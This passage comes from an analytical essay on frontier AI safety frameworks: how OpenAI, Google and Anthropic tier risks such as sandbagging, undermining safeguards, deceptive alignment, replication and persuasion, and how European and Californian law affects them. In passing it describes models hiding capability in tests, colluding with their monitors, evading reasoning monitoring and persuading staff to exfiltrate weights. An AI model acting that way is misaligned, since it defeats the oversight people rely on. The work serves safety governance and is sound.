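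At the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, for example, Google can accept the remaining risk because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to significant harm. If the risk from use inside the company is too high, Google adds protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, and it can continue developing the model in the meantime.

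Google also says it may wait until a model reaches a level to choose the specific protections. This weakens the argument from preparation, because a developer can set a threshold before it knows which safeguards will be right. Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation weakens the argument further, because Google set that threshold while describing the research as "nascent".

A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), calls the lower thresholds good practice and recommends that other companies consider something similar. But it also raises the main objection to them, which is that they are poorly defined. For CBRN weapons, the two levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and Google does not explain the distinction. The definition of the stealth level is vague, and it isn't clear which tests Google would use to decide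 whether a model had reached it. A supporter of OpenAI's list would say that these problems come from setting a threshold too soon. A vague threshold could even be worse than none, if Google declared a model to be below it without a meaningful test and this reassured people outside the company.

Google can reply that even a vague threshold forces it to reach a conclusion. It has to assess each new frontier model against its levels before the first external release, and critics can then ask how it reached that conclusion. OpenAI, by contrast, can leave a Research Category unexamined for a given model without breaking its rules. Google's argument is fairly convincing for risks that grow gradually, provided that it publishes enough for critics to check its assessments.

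OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025, saying that those levels played no part in how it carried out its preparedness work. That is a reason to avoid levels that have no consequences. Reaching Google's lower levels, by contrast, triggers a review.

### Enabling capabilities as conditions

The second argument for OpenAI's approach applies even to an enabling capability that researchers can measure perfectly. The steps are:

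1. A threshold is useful because it lets a developer match safeguards to the harm a capability could cause.
2. The harm from an enabling capability depends on what else the model can do. A model that hides its knowledge of biology is dangerous only if it has dangerous knowledge to hide.
3. A separate threshold would therefore demand the same safeguards for harmless models as for dangerous ones.
4. An enabling capability does its damage by making the tests or safeguards for other risks unreliable.
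5. So a developer should treat it as a condition on those risks, and change the tests or safeguards when it finds the capability in a model.

OpenAI's listed responses to sandbagging, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards fit this design. For example, suppose OpenAI is testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and a score of 60 out of 100 indicates that the model may have High capability. The model scores 45, but researchers find signs that it is holding back.

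OpenAI responds to sandbagging by adjusting the model's score. Its researchers can look for a way to draw out the model's full ability, perhaps with further training, and use the new result. If they can't find one, OpenAI can compare a cautious upper estimate, rather than the measured score, with the threshold score. For example, if the model scored 45 but could plausibly be hiding 20 points of ability, OpenAI would use a score of 65 and treat the model as possibly High. Making sandbagging a Tracked Category would not by itself correct the biology score.

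Long-range autonomy changes which safeguards a model needs. At High in biology, OpenAI ordinarily requires protection against theft of the weights and misuse by people, and at High in self-improvement it requires only protection against theft. Neither requirement covers a model that causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI does require protection against misalignment at High in cybersecurity, for large-scale use inside the company. For a model with long-range autonomy, it requires a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High in any Tracked Category.

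In that report, OpenAI has to answer every plausible route to harm with at least one of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values in new situations.
- It consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring systems can detect harmful actions and stop them.
- The model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

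If the model has long-range autonomy, OpenAI can no longer make the first claim, so it has to prove one of the others.

Undermining safeguards makes some of the remaining claims harder to prove. If researchers discovered that the model colludes with the AI system that monitors it, OpenAI could not rely on that monitor alone. It could require human approval for the model's actions, keep logs that the model cannot edit, or cut off its internet access. OpenAI also suggests testing such oversight by having red-teamers train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and check how reliably the monitors catch it.

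So these conditions could change a release decision even without a separate threshold for the enabling capabilities. OpenAI followed similar logic with Astra when it named unauthorised action by the model itself as one of two routes to severe cyber harm that its safeguards had to cover.

The most serious problem is that two of the conditions depend on the test results that sandbagging corrupts. The responses to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards start only at High, so if a model hid its skill in biology well enough, neither would apply. Protection would then depend on OpenAI noticing the sandbagging, which it does not promise to test for in every covered model. OpenAI would also need a reasonable estimate of the hidden ability, *h*. If the estimate were very large, every model would count as dangerous, and if it were zero, the condition would have no effect.

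OpenAI could solve much of this by applying the checks to all of its strongest models, whatever their scores in the Tracked Categories. It has taken steps toward this. The monitoring it introduced in August 2026 covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

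That would justify the conditions, but not a separate list for these capabilities. If a capability affects every tracked risk, developers have good reason to test for it whenever they test for those risks, and they can write the condition into the rules for full tracking. The only reason to wait is that the tests are not ready, which is the argument from preparation again. The claim that a separate threshold would burden harmless models is also too strong. Google has a threshold for stealth, and when a model reaches it, Google reviews the model and can consider how dangerous it is likely to be.

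### What each argument predicts

If the argument from preparation is right, OpenAI should have produced better threat models and tests for the listed risks since April 2025. It should promote risks as the tests mature and before models gain the capabilities, and most new Tracked Categories should come from the list. If OpenAI promoted no risks in 20 months, that would be weak evidence against the argument, because some of this research is hard. It would be much stronger evidence against it if a model gained a listed capability while OpenAI was still working out how to measure it, or if good tests appeared and OpenAI made no decision.

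If the argument for conditions is right, OpenAI will never move sandbagging or undermining safeguards to its tracked list, so their absence from that list isn't evidence of whether the conditions work. The relevant evidence is how OpenAI handles models at or near High or Critical. It should check them for sandbagging, write misalignment reports for the autonomous ones, and adjust its safeguards to any bad behaviour it finds. The most convincing evidence would be a condition changing the outcome, such as OpenAI treating a model as High despite a low score. A condition would have failed if OpenAI found sandbagging and used the original score anyway.

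If Google's design is better, its models should reach the lower thresholds first, and Google should do something useful before they reach the higher ones. The lower thresholds will have added little if models reach both levels at about the same time, or if Google does only what it would have done anyway.

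## The case that a separate list postpones safeguards

Critics of OpenAI's Research Categories mostly agree that the listed risks deserve research. They object that OpenAI has promised little beyond research, so it can put off thresholds and safeguards until its models already have the capabilities that create those risks.

### Objections to the 2025 framework

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, reviewed the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called the Research Categories good in one short paragraph. In his reading, the important parts of the framework are the thresholds and the safeguards for High capability, which don't include the Research Categories. He thought the framework was clearly better than the 2023 version but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment.

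Stein-Perlman mainly objects that nobody can tell whether or when OpenAI will measure the capabilities on the list. This matters most for long-range autonomy, which may determine whether OpenAI has to protect against a misaligned model at all. OpenAI also doesn't have to publish the measurements. Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI's guidance on misaligned models ignores the capability to undermine safeguards, which is one of OpenAI's own Research Categories. Under that guidance, good behaviour in tests counts as evidence that a model is safe, but a scheming model could do harm so rarely that no test would catch it.

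In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a risk is no smaller just because researchers cannot yet quantify it, and he feared that OpenAI would postpone dealing with such risks "until too late". He wanted OpenAI to track them anyway, judge them qualitatively, and treat a model as High if it might be High. At the very least, he wrote, OpenAI should define High and Critical for each listed risk, even without a way to measure them.

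For autonomous replication, Mowshowitz proposed a definition from OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model would be Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, and High if it could do so once someone had told it which approaches to use. This is a good answer to the argument that OpenAI cannot rule out a level it has not defined, because OpenAI had already defined one. It does not solve how to test for that level safely, and Mowshowitz accepted that the assessment might have to rely on judgement. He also cited RepliBench, a new set of replication tests, as evidence that models were already close.

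He first read OpenAI's definition of replication as excluding models that spread by hacking or using other tracked capabilities, but wrote that he had since received assurances that OpenAI did not mean this. If those assurances are accurate, the category covers more of the realistic cases than its wording suggests, so the lack of a threshold matters more.

Mowshowitz also rejected OpenAI's plan to make safeguards robust to models that try to undermine them. He argued that OpenAI shouldn't consider releasing a dangerous model that is actively working against its controls. OpenAI treats this behaviour as a condition on other risks, which leads it to ask whether the controls will hold before it asks whether to release the model.

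He objected most to the removal of persuasion. He thought only one criterion could exclude it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agreed that a developer can leave out harms that people can fix later, but argued that people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to fix anything. Such a model might also convince its testers that it was not persuasive. He wanted persuasion back in the framework, and reported that OpenAI's o3 model had recommended restoring it at least as a Research Category. Stein-Perlman, another critic of the framework, thought OpenAI was right to drop it.

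### What the framework demands, requests and allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory to test how binding the framework is. The theory studies which actions an object makes possible, easy or unavoidable for a particular person. In its terms, a turnstile "demands" a ticket, while a sign asking visitors to buy one only "requests" it. The researchers applied these terms to what the framework means for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's safety committee.

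| Term | Meaning | Example in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | People must take the action and cannot work around it. | None |
| Request | The policy calls for the action, but people can avoid it. | Systematic testing for Tracked Categories; research without systematic testing for Research Categories |
| Encourage or discourage | The policy makes an action easier or harder. | Encourages release of models with only medium capability for severe harm |
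| Refuse | The policy rules the action out. | The SAG cannot block the leadership's decisions |
| Allow | The policy leaves people free to act or not. | Testing for other risks; rejecting the SAG's advice |

They then compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. The framework requests testing for some of the risks in three categories and merely allows it in 18. For the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, it requests some research.

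Coggins and colleagues' main conclusion, that the framework guarantees nothing, depends heavily on their method. They stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and that the chief executive can bypass its tests. Almost any voluntary policy, even a much stricter one, would fail on those grounds. They also studied the framework's text rather than OpenAI's practice. They mention that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for autonomous capabilities, deception and scheming, which the framework allowed but did not require.

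Promoting a risk to full tracking would turn a request for research into a request for testing and safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership could still override that request. Critics who want a risk promoted are therefore asking for a weaker guarantee than the phrase "full tracking" suggests.

### The argument from incentives

None of these critics sets out the whole argument about incentives, but their objections support one with four premises:

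1. Putting a risk on the list costs a developer little.
2. No deadline forces the developer to decide whether to promote it.
3. The people who decide on promotion run the company that would pay for it.
4. Once a risk is on the list, outsiders tend to assume that the developer is handling it.

If these are true, a developer has a constant reason to leave a risk where it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

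OpenAI can meet its duties on a Research Category with little spending, because it has promised no minimum amount of research. Safeguards can cost far more. When OpenAI tightened the security of its research environments after the Hugging Face breach, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could reply that listing a risk should be cheap, because a company that had to spend heavily on every risk it named would name fewer. Most developers name none. That is a good reason to let developers add a risk without spending much, but a weaker reason to let them leave it on the list for years on the same terms.

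The rules set no deadlines. OpenAI's best defence is that research does not follow a timetable, and it calls the framework a "living document" that it will update as it learns. But OpenAI could set a date for adopting a provisional threshold like the one Mowshowitz proposed, because that would require no new research.

OpenAI's leadership has the final word on whether a risk is promoted to full tracking. As Coggins and colleagues point out, it also decides how much money and staff the framework gets. It therefore controls the research that could produce the evidence for promotion. If it funds little research, the threat models stay immature and the case for promotion stays weak.

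A dispute in August 2026 added to this concern. OpenAI denied a Financial Times report, repeated by The Next Web, that it had dissolved its preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said the team still existed and that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, which are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson did not mention anyone responsible for replication or sandbagging. This is only slight evidence that nobody is, because a short press statement would naturally focus on the main areas.

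OpenAI can answer that its leaders would also suffer from a disaster and have made large sacrifices to avoid one, as when they delayed Astra. But OpenAI had written the cyber threshold before Astra reached it, so ignoring the result would have been conspicuous. Not writing a threshold for replication attracts much less attention.

The evidence that listing a risk makes it look handled is mixed. When OpenAI published the framework, Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was "adding" research categories, including one for models that replicate themselves or prevent shutdown. Replication had previously been part of a fully tracked category, so readers could have mistaken a demotion for an expansion. OpenAI explained the change in a box in the framework, but was less clear in its change log, where it described nuclear risk as moving to the list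 but presented autonomy and replication as part of a new set of categories. Mowshowitz warned his readers that the log was incomplete.

Mowshowitz objected to the demotion of replication, so the list did not reassure him about that risk. He accepted the demotion of nuclear risk, writing that he was "satisfied this is still getting the proper share of attention", but he might have done so without the list because he considered biological weapons a much bigger danger. METR's table omitted the Research Categories, which suggests that people are sometimes more likely to overlook the list than to be reassured by it.

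### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it applied the cyber safeguards anyway.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not implemented the required protections against misalignment. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Stein-Perlman had pointed out the same ambiguity when the framework came out.

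The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's rule requiring these protections for large-scale use inside the company doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the description of the risk. If OpenAI's reading is right, a capability with no threshold and no required test can determine whether a fully tracked risk gets one of its main safeguards. Leaving autonomy on the list would then also weaken protection against cyberattacks.

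OpenAI's position on the risk itself is still reasonable, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack on its own initiative. However, under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to make that argument in a safeguards report for the SAG to judge, a step it could skip under its own reading. The case shows how the list can postpone a safeguard, but not that the safeguard would have prevented any harm. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported new questions about whether OpenAI had complied with the same requirement.

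### Failing to promote and helping to demote

The critics' objections support two claims. The weaker is that listing a risk does not lead the developer to track it fully. The developer does so only if something else, such as an accident or a new law, makes it act. Even if this is true, the list could be harmless, because the same risks might otherwise have gone unmentioned. The claim would justify adding deadlines or provisional thresholds, but not necessarily abolishing the list.

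The stronger claim is that the list makes it easier to demote a risk. A company that wants to stop fully tracking a risk would normally have to defend dropping it. With an intermediate list, it can say that it is still studying the risk, and fewer people will object. Mowshowitz's reactions fit this claim, since he accepted moving nuclear risk to the list but did not accept removing persuasion.

The stronger claim is that having a list leads developers to demote risks they would otherwise have kept under full tracking. Critics can't prove this by counting demotions without evidence of what the developer would have done with no list. The claim is hard to prove because OpenAI removed persuasion from full tracking without putting it on the list at all. Without a list, it might have removed replication too, in which case the list preserved some attention to a risk that would otherwise have received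 none. If the claim is true, though, developers would need rules for demotion as well as deadlines for promotion. One such rule would be to keep the existing threshold and tests until the developer could show that the danger had fallen.

### Where the two sides part

OpenAI presents the list as a possible route to full tracking, while its critics expect risks to stay on it. The record of changes since 2023 provides some evidence of who is right.

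Even if OpenAI moved no risks from the list to full tracking, that would not settle the argument, because OpenAI could say that its work on the listed risks had protected people anyway. Critics doubt that this work happens reliably when nothing requires it.

The two sides also differ on whether outside pressure does more than the list to bring about safeguards. After OpenAI dropped persuasion, European and Californian law led it to put manipulation back into one of its published frameworks, though without a threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to look for, among other things, attempts to defeat safeguards, which is close to one of its Research Categories. Critics can say that OpenAI acted only after an accident. OpenAI can reply that it had been monitoring models for some time and was extending that work. The better account depends largely on how much OpenAI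 had done about the listed risks before the breach.

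## Which risks have moved between tiers since 2023, and why

OpenAI has never moved a risk from its Research Categories up to full tracking. When it created the five categories, it moved three down from full tracking, and the other two were new. The table shows the main changes at the three developers that have had more than one tier, starting from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

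| Date and developer | Risk | Change | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Google | Autonomous replication | Removal | None in the announcement |
| February 2025, Google | Deceptive alignment | New, with exploratory levels | To detect when a model could undermine human control |
| April 2025, OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Stayed fully tracked, under its own name | A distinct risk with its own tests |
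| April 2025, OpenAI | Long-range autonomy | Demotion | Threat model not mature enough |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Demotion | Threat model not mature enough |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological | Demotion | Full study needs classified information |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion | Removal | Does not fit the criteria, given the definition of severe harm |
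| April 2025, OpenAI | Sandbagging; undermining safeguards | New on the list | None specific to either |
| September 2025, Google | Harmful manipulation | New, as an exploratory CCL | Builds on Google's research into manipulation |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Cyber operations | Removal from the list | None in the changelog |
| April 2026, Google | Stealth and situational awareness | From an exploratory level to a TCL | To spot less extreme risks sooner |

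### How OpenAI divided its four original categories

OpenAI had only one tier in 2023. It wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so it grouped several risks under each category. Persuasion included deception and social engineering, and model autonomy included replication and AI research.

OpenAI had a process for adding risks to its framework but no intermediate list for them. Its preparedness team looked for dangers that nobody had yet identified. If the team thought a new risk belonged in the framework, it would send the evidence for and against to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If OpenAI's leadership then accepted the risk, it would immediately become a tracked category. But all three of today's Tracked Categories come from the original four, so this process never produced a lasting addition.

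By demoting replication, OpenAI removed some strict rules. Under the 2023 framework, a model would be rated critical if it could replicate in the wild, or escape with its own weights past OpenAI's existing security. OpenAI could not develop such a model further until safeguards had brought the risk down to high. It also promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. It sketched some tests, such as whether a model could buy server space, find and complete freelance jobs, or break through the defences around its own weights. These were illustrations without real results, but they show that OpenAI had a fairly concrete idea of what to measure.

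OpenAI had a good reason to split model autonomy into separate categories. The critical level covered a model that could replicate, escape or do AI research without help, but the high level covered only AI research, so a model could have been rated high without anyone learning whether it could copy itself. Separate categories would fix this even if OpenAI fully tracked all of them. OpenAI kept self-improvement under full tracking but moved long-range autonomy and replication to the list of risks it does not fully track, because the threat models for those two were immature.

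OpenAI cited no finding that replication had become less dangerous or harder to test. In 2023 it had called its thresholds for every category "speculative" and used them anyway. The main change in 2025 was that OpenAI wanted more certainty before fully tracking a risk. This supports the critics' worry about demotion, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had labelled the first framework a beta version and had since learned which parts worked.

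OpenAI also changed the thresholds for the risks it kept. In 2023, its example of the Critical level for AI research was a model that could find and validate a twofold gain in computing efficiency on its own. The 2025 version is probably harder to reach, because it required a superhuman research agent, or a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made the Critical level easier to reach. One route to it had required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, and OpenAI changed this to many well-protected critical systems. The 2025 revision therefore tightened at least one rule, even though every risk that changed tier moved down or out.

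### The removal of persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 levels for persuasion, a model rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI described such a model as a potential weapon for controlling nation-states.

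OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework sixteen months after publishing the 2023 version, which had used persuasion as its first worked example. In the example, the preparedness team rates a newly trained model high for persuasion. OpenAI holds back the model, secures it against theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations, and adds safeguards. It releases the model only after further tests show that the remaining risk is medium and, if a qualified auditor is available, an outside audit confirms this.

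OpenAI's definition of severe harm only partly explains its decision to stop tracking persuasion. The 2023 framework also defined catastrophe by deaths, severe injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election fitted that definition poorly too, but OpenAI included persuasion anyway. In 2025 it began requiring each tracked risk to meet all five criteria, and then applied its definition of severe harm more strictly.

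A reasonable argument for removal is that political manipulation often depends less on the model than on who uses it and how widely they spread its output. OpenAI can ban political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations without measuring a model's persuasiveness. It also supports labels that record where media came from, and state laws on this. These measures could help even if a model is no more persuasive than a person, because the model can still write far more.

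This case is much weaker for a model that can persuade almost anyone. The tests sketched in the 2023 framework included checking whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights elsewhere or running code with a hidden flaw. Rules for users don't address that danger, because the model would be persuading the employees who operate the safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework moved part of the old persuasion category to the list of risks it monitors but does not fully track. On that list, long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering when a plan needs it, and undermining safeguards includes deception. Saying that OpenAI removed persuasion completely therefore slightly overstates the change. OpenAI no longer requires itself to measure how persuasive a new model is and hold it back if the result is too high, but it says it still studies persuasion.

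### No promotions and no new framework

OpenAI had not changed its Tracked Categories by November 2026, and none of its five Research Categories had moved into them. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models it released that month, assesses biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as Tracked Categories.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement while GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, did not. Both were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Self-improvement is the only part of the old autonomy category that OpenAI still fully tracks, and its threshold lets outsiders see that the two models differ. OpenAI has no equivalent rating for replication or long-range autonomy.

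OpenAI had also not published its new framework by early December 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting its existing framework, most of which Axios dated to 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI said more cautiously that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment.

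OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current protections by stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolated environments. When employees start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour, and on release it adds protection against misuse at scale. The document does not replace the framework's categories or thresholds.

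If OpenAI organised its next framework in the same way, promotion might matter less. The company would monitor and isolate every model in training, whether or not the model had reached a threshold for replication. But someone would still have to decide when those protections were no longer enough, which is the purpose of a threshold.

### Three changes of course at Google

Google dropped a threshold for replication two months before OpenAI did. Its first framework, published in May 2024, had a Critical Capability Level for autonomy, which a model would reach by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. Google planned to look for early warning signs of this ability and to draw up a response if it found them. It removed the autonomy domain in version 2, published in February 2025. In its announcement, Google highlighted three changes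 (recommended security levels, a more consistent process for safeguards at deployment, and an approach to deceptive alignment) but did not mention removing this threshold. Google has not restored replication as a separate area.

Google attracted little attention for demoting a risk without an intermediate list, which is evidence against the claim that developers need such a list to make demotion acceptable. OpenAI at least kept a public definition of replication and a promise to research it, so readers of its framework can still learn that the risk exists and ask what happened to the research.

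Deceptive alignment moved in the opposite direction. The term describes a model that appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. In version 2, Google introduced two levels for it, based on a model's ability to reason about its own situation and act strategically. A model reaches the lower level when Google cannot rule out that it would undermine human control if left unprotected, and the higher level when Google cannot rule this out even with people monitoring the model's reasoning. Google proposed automated monitoring of written reasoning for the lower level and said that suitable protections for the higher level were still being researched. It did not recommend a security level for either.

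In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google kept these levels as exploratory but made firmer commitments on a related risk. If a model reached a critical capability level (CCL) for automated AI research, Google would consider misalignment as well as misuse, and would review a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before external release. Internal use matters because a model can do much of its research, and any sabotage of it, without being released to the public.

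Google then turned the lower level, which had been exploratory fourteen months earlier, into the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness in version 3.1 (April 2026). The definition hardly changed, but a model that reaches the level now needs regular misalignment assessments and an acceptable level of risk before external release.

This is the closest any of the three developers has come to promoting a risk. A TCL carries weaker duties than a CCL, but the change shows that a developer can attach duties to an enabling capability without waiting for a precise test. GovAI's criticism that the definition is vague still applies.

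Google added harmful manipulation directly to its upper tier in version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google's first framework and version 2 had not included it. The new critical capability level (CCL) was still exploratory in version 3.1. Both companies describe the science as young, and Google responded by setting a provisional threshold while OpenAI declined to set one.

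### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, between OpenAI's removal of persuasion and Google's addition of manipulation. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and both companies signed it. The safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, has four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

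- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, for example across large populations or among important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These could include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and extreme concentrations of power. A developer has some freedom to decide which of these its model could pose, but once it identifies one as systemic, it must analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code has no category for systemic risks that a developer only researches.

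The Code treats many of the capabilities on OpenAI's list as sources of risk, including acting autonomously, evading human oversight, replicating, and recognising an evaluation. This resembles the argument that enabling capabilities should be conditions on other risks rather than separate categories. However, the Code requires developers to consider these capabilities when assessing loss of control in every covered model, while OpenAI's framework requires a misalignment report for long-range autonomy only if the model is also High or Critical in another area.

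California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a narrower definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- Given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
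- Carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evaded the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on California's list, so the legal pressure on OpenAI to address it came from Europe. But California does require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Promises in that framework therefore have legal force, unlike those in a voluntary policy.

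OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. The framework defines loss of control with the Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, then adds California's list of crimes. Law clearly caused this change, because OpenAI says it designed the document to meet baseline legal requirements.

The evidence that the law influenced Google is weaker. In September 2025, Google wrote that misaligned models might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, two months after almost the same words appeared in the Code. It credited its manipulation threshold to its own research. The law may have affected the timing, but Google's researchers and the Code's drafters took part in the same discussion, so the similar wording does not prove that one document influenced the other.

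### OpenAI's two documents compared

OpenAI's two documents largely agree on the risks it fully tracks. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers in the legal document closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The documents differ on risks that the Preparedness Framework lists only as a Research Category or omits.

| | Preparedness Framework: related Research Categories | Legal document: loss of control | Legal document: manipulation |
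|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | None | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement | None |
| Tests before release | None required | Automated tests of whether a model has reached a new tier | OpenAI is still developing an approach and prefers monitoring after release |
| Effect on release | Extra safeguards, mainly if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | The same rule, but no tier to help apply it |
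| Reporting | Summaries of research where feasible | A report on each covered model | A report on each covered model |
| Changes to the document | No promise to give reasons | Published within 30 days, with reasons | Published within 30 days, with reasons |

OpenAI says in the legal document that it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. It also decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Unlike the Research Categories, this schedule gives outsiders a regular occasion to ask about deception and autonomy.

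The legal document is weaker on what OpenAI must do once a model reaches a tier. OpenAI attaches no particular safeguard to any tier for loss of control, and it judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework is more specific once its conditions apply, because OpenAI must then write a misalignment report addressing each route to harm. OpenAI has not linked the two documents, and it would be an improvement if reaching a tier in the legal document triggered the report described in the Preparedness Framework.

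The tiers would also be hard to apply. A model at the middle tier completes long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when someone monitors its reasoning. A model might gain one of these abilities before the other, and OpenAI does not say where it would place a model that had only one. Separate thresholds for autonomy and evasion would avoid this problem.

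Replication is harder to find in OpenAI's legal document than in its Preparedness Framework. The Code includes replication among the possible causes of loss of control, but OpenAI's document mentions misalignment, deception and self-improvement and leaves replication out. The closest it comes is its top tier's example of a model acquiring resources.

Manipulation remains the largest gap. Under the Code, signatories should set measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. OpenAI has none for manipulation, so on a plain reading it falls short of the Code. OpenAI argues that it can address influence operations better by watching for them after release. That is plausible for covert political campaigns, where a pattern across many accounts may be easier to detect than a dangerous ability in one model. It is less convincing for private conversations in which a model gradually gains influence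 over someone who never complains.

The legal document includes nuclear risk under the general heading of CBRN weapons, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. European and Californian law has therefore led OpenAI to name most of the risks it demoted or removed in 2025, though not replication. In response to the law, OpenAI has added new levels only for loss of control, and it calls most of them exploratory.

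### What the counts can show

The table shows three demotions and three removals across the three developers. OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy, replication and nuclear risk, and removed persuasion. Google removed its replication threshold, and Anthropic removed cyber operations, which had been on an intermediate list rather than fully tracked. No risk has been promoted to full tracking, unless Google's TCL for stealth counts.

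The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that listing a risk leads to full tracking. OpenAI made all three demotions in one document, using one new set of criteria, so they are closer to a single decision than to three. OpenAI also could not have promoted a risk from the list in that document, because the document introduced the list.

The 20 months since then are not much more informative. If each of the five Research Categories had the same steady chance of promotion and would wait four years on average, the chance of seeing no promotions in that time would be about one in eight. Five risks waiting 20 months each make about 8.3 years of waiting in total, and the chance is *e* to the power of −8.3/4.

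The calculation is also unfair to OpenAI, because more research alone probably cannot promote sandbagging or undermining safeguards under the present criteria, and assessing nuclear risk requires classified information. If only long-range autonomy and replication could be promoted, the chance of no promotions rises to more than 40%. Even if the average wait for those two were two years, the chance would be about 19%.

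OpenAI has to change its framework to promote a risk. It decides when to do that, and it has not published a new version since it created the list. It has therefore had no revision in which to show whether it would promote a risk, although these figures are based on the assumption that it could do so at any time. Google published three revisions between February 2025 and April 2026, and in each it changed how it treated replication, deception or manipulation. Google's risks moved in different directions, but they moved because it kept revising the document. OpenAI has promoted no risks mostly because it has not revised its framework.

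## What listing has led to for autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards

OpenAI has done a lot of work on long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards without making any of them a Tracked Category. Much of it appears in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. The tests have improved since April 2025, but OpenAI still has no threshold for any of these capabilities. Most of the safeguards it added in 2026 followed either a result in cybersecurity, which is a Tracked Category, or a serious accident.

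### What the system cards report

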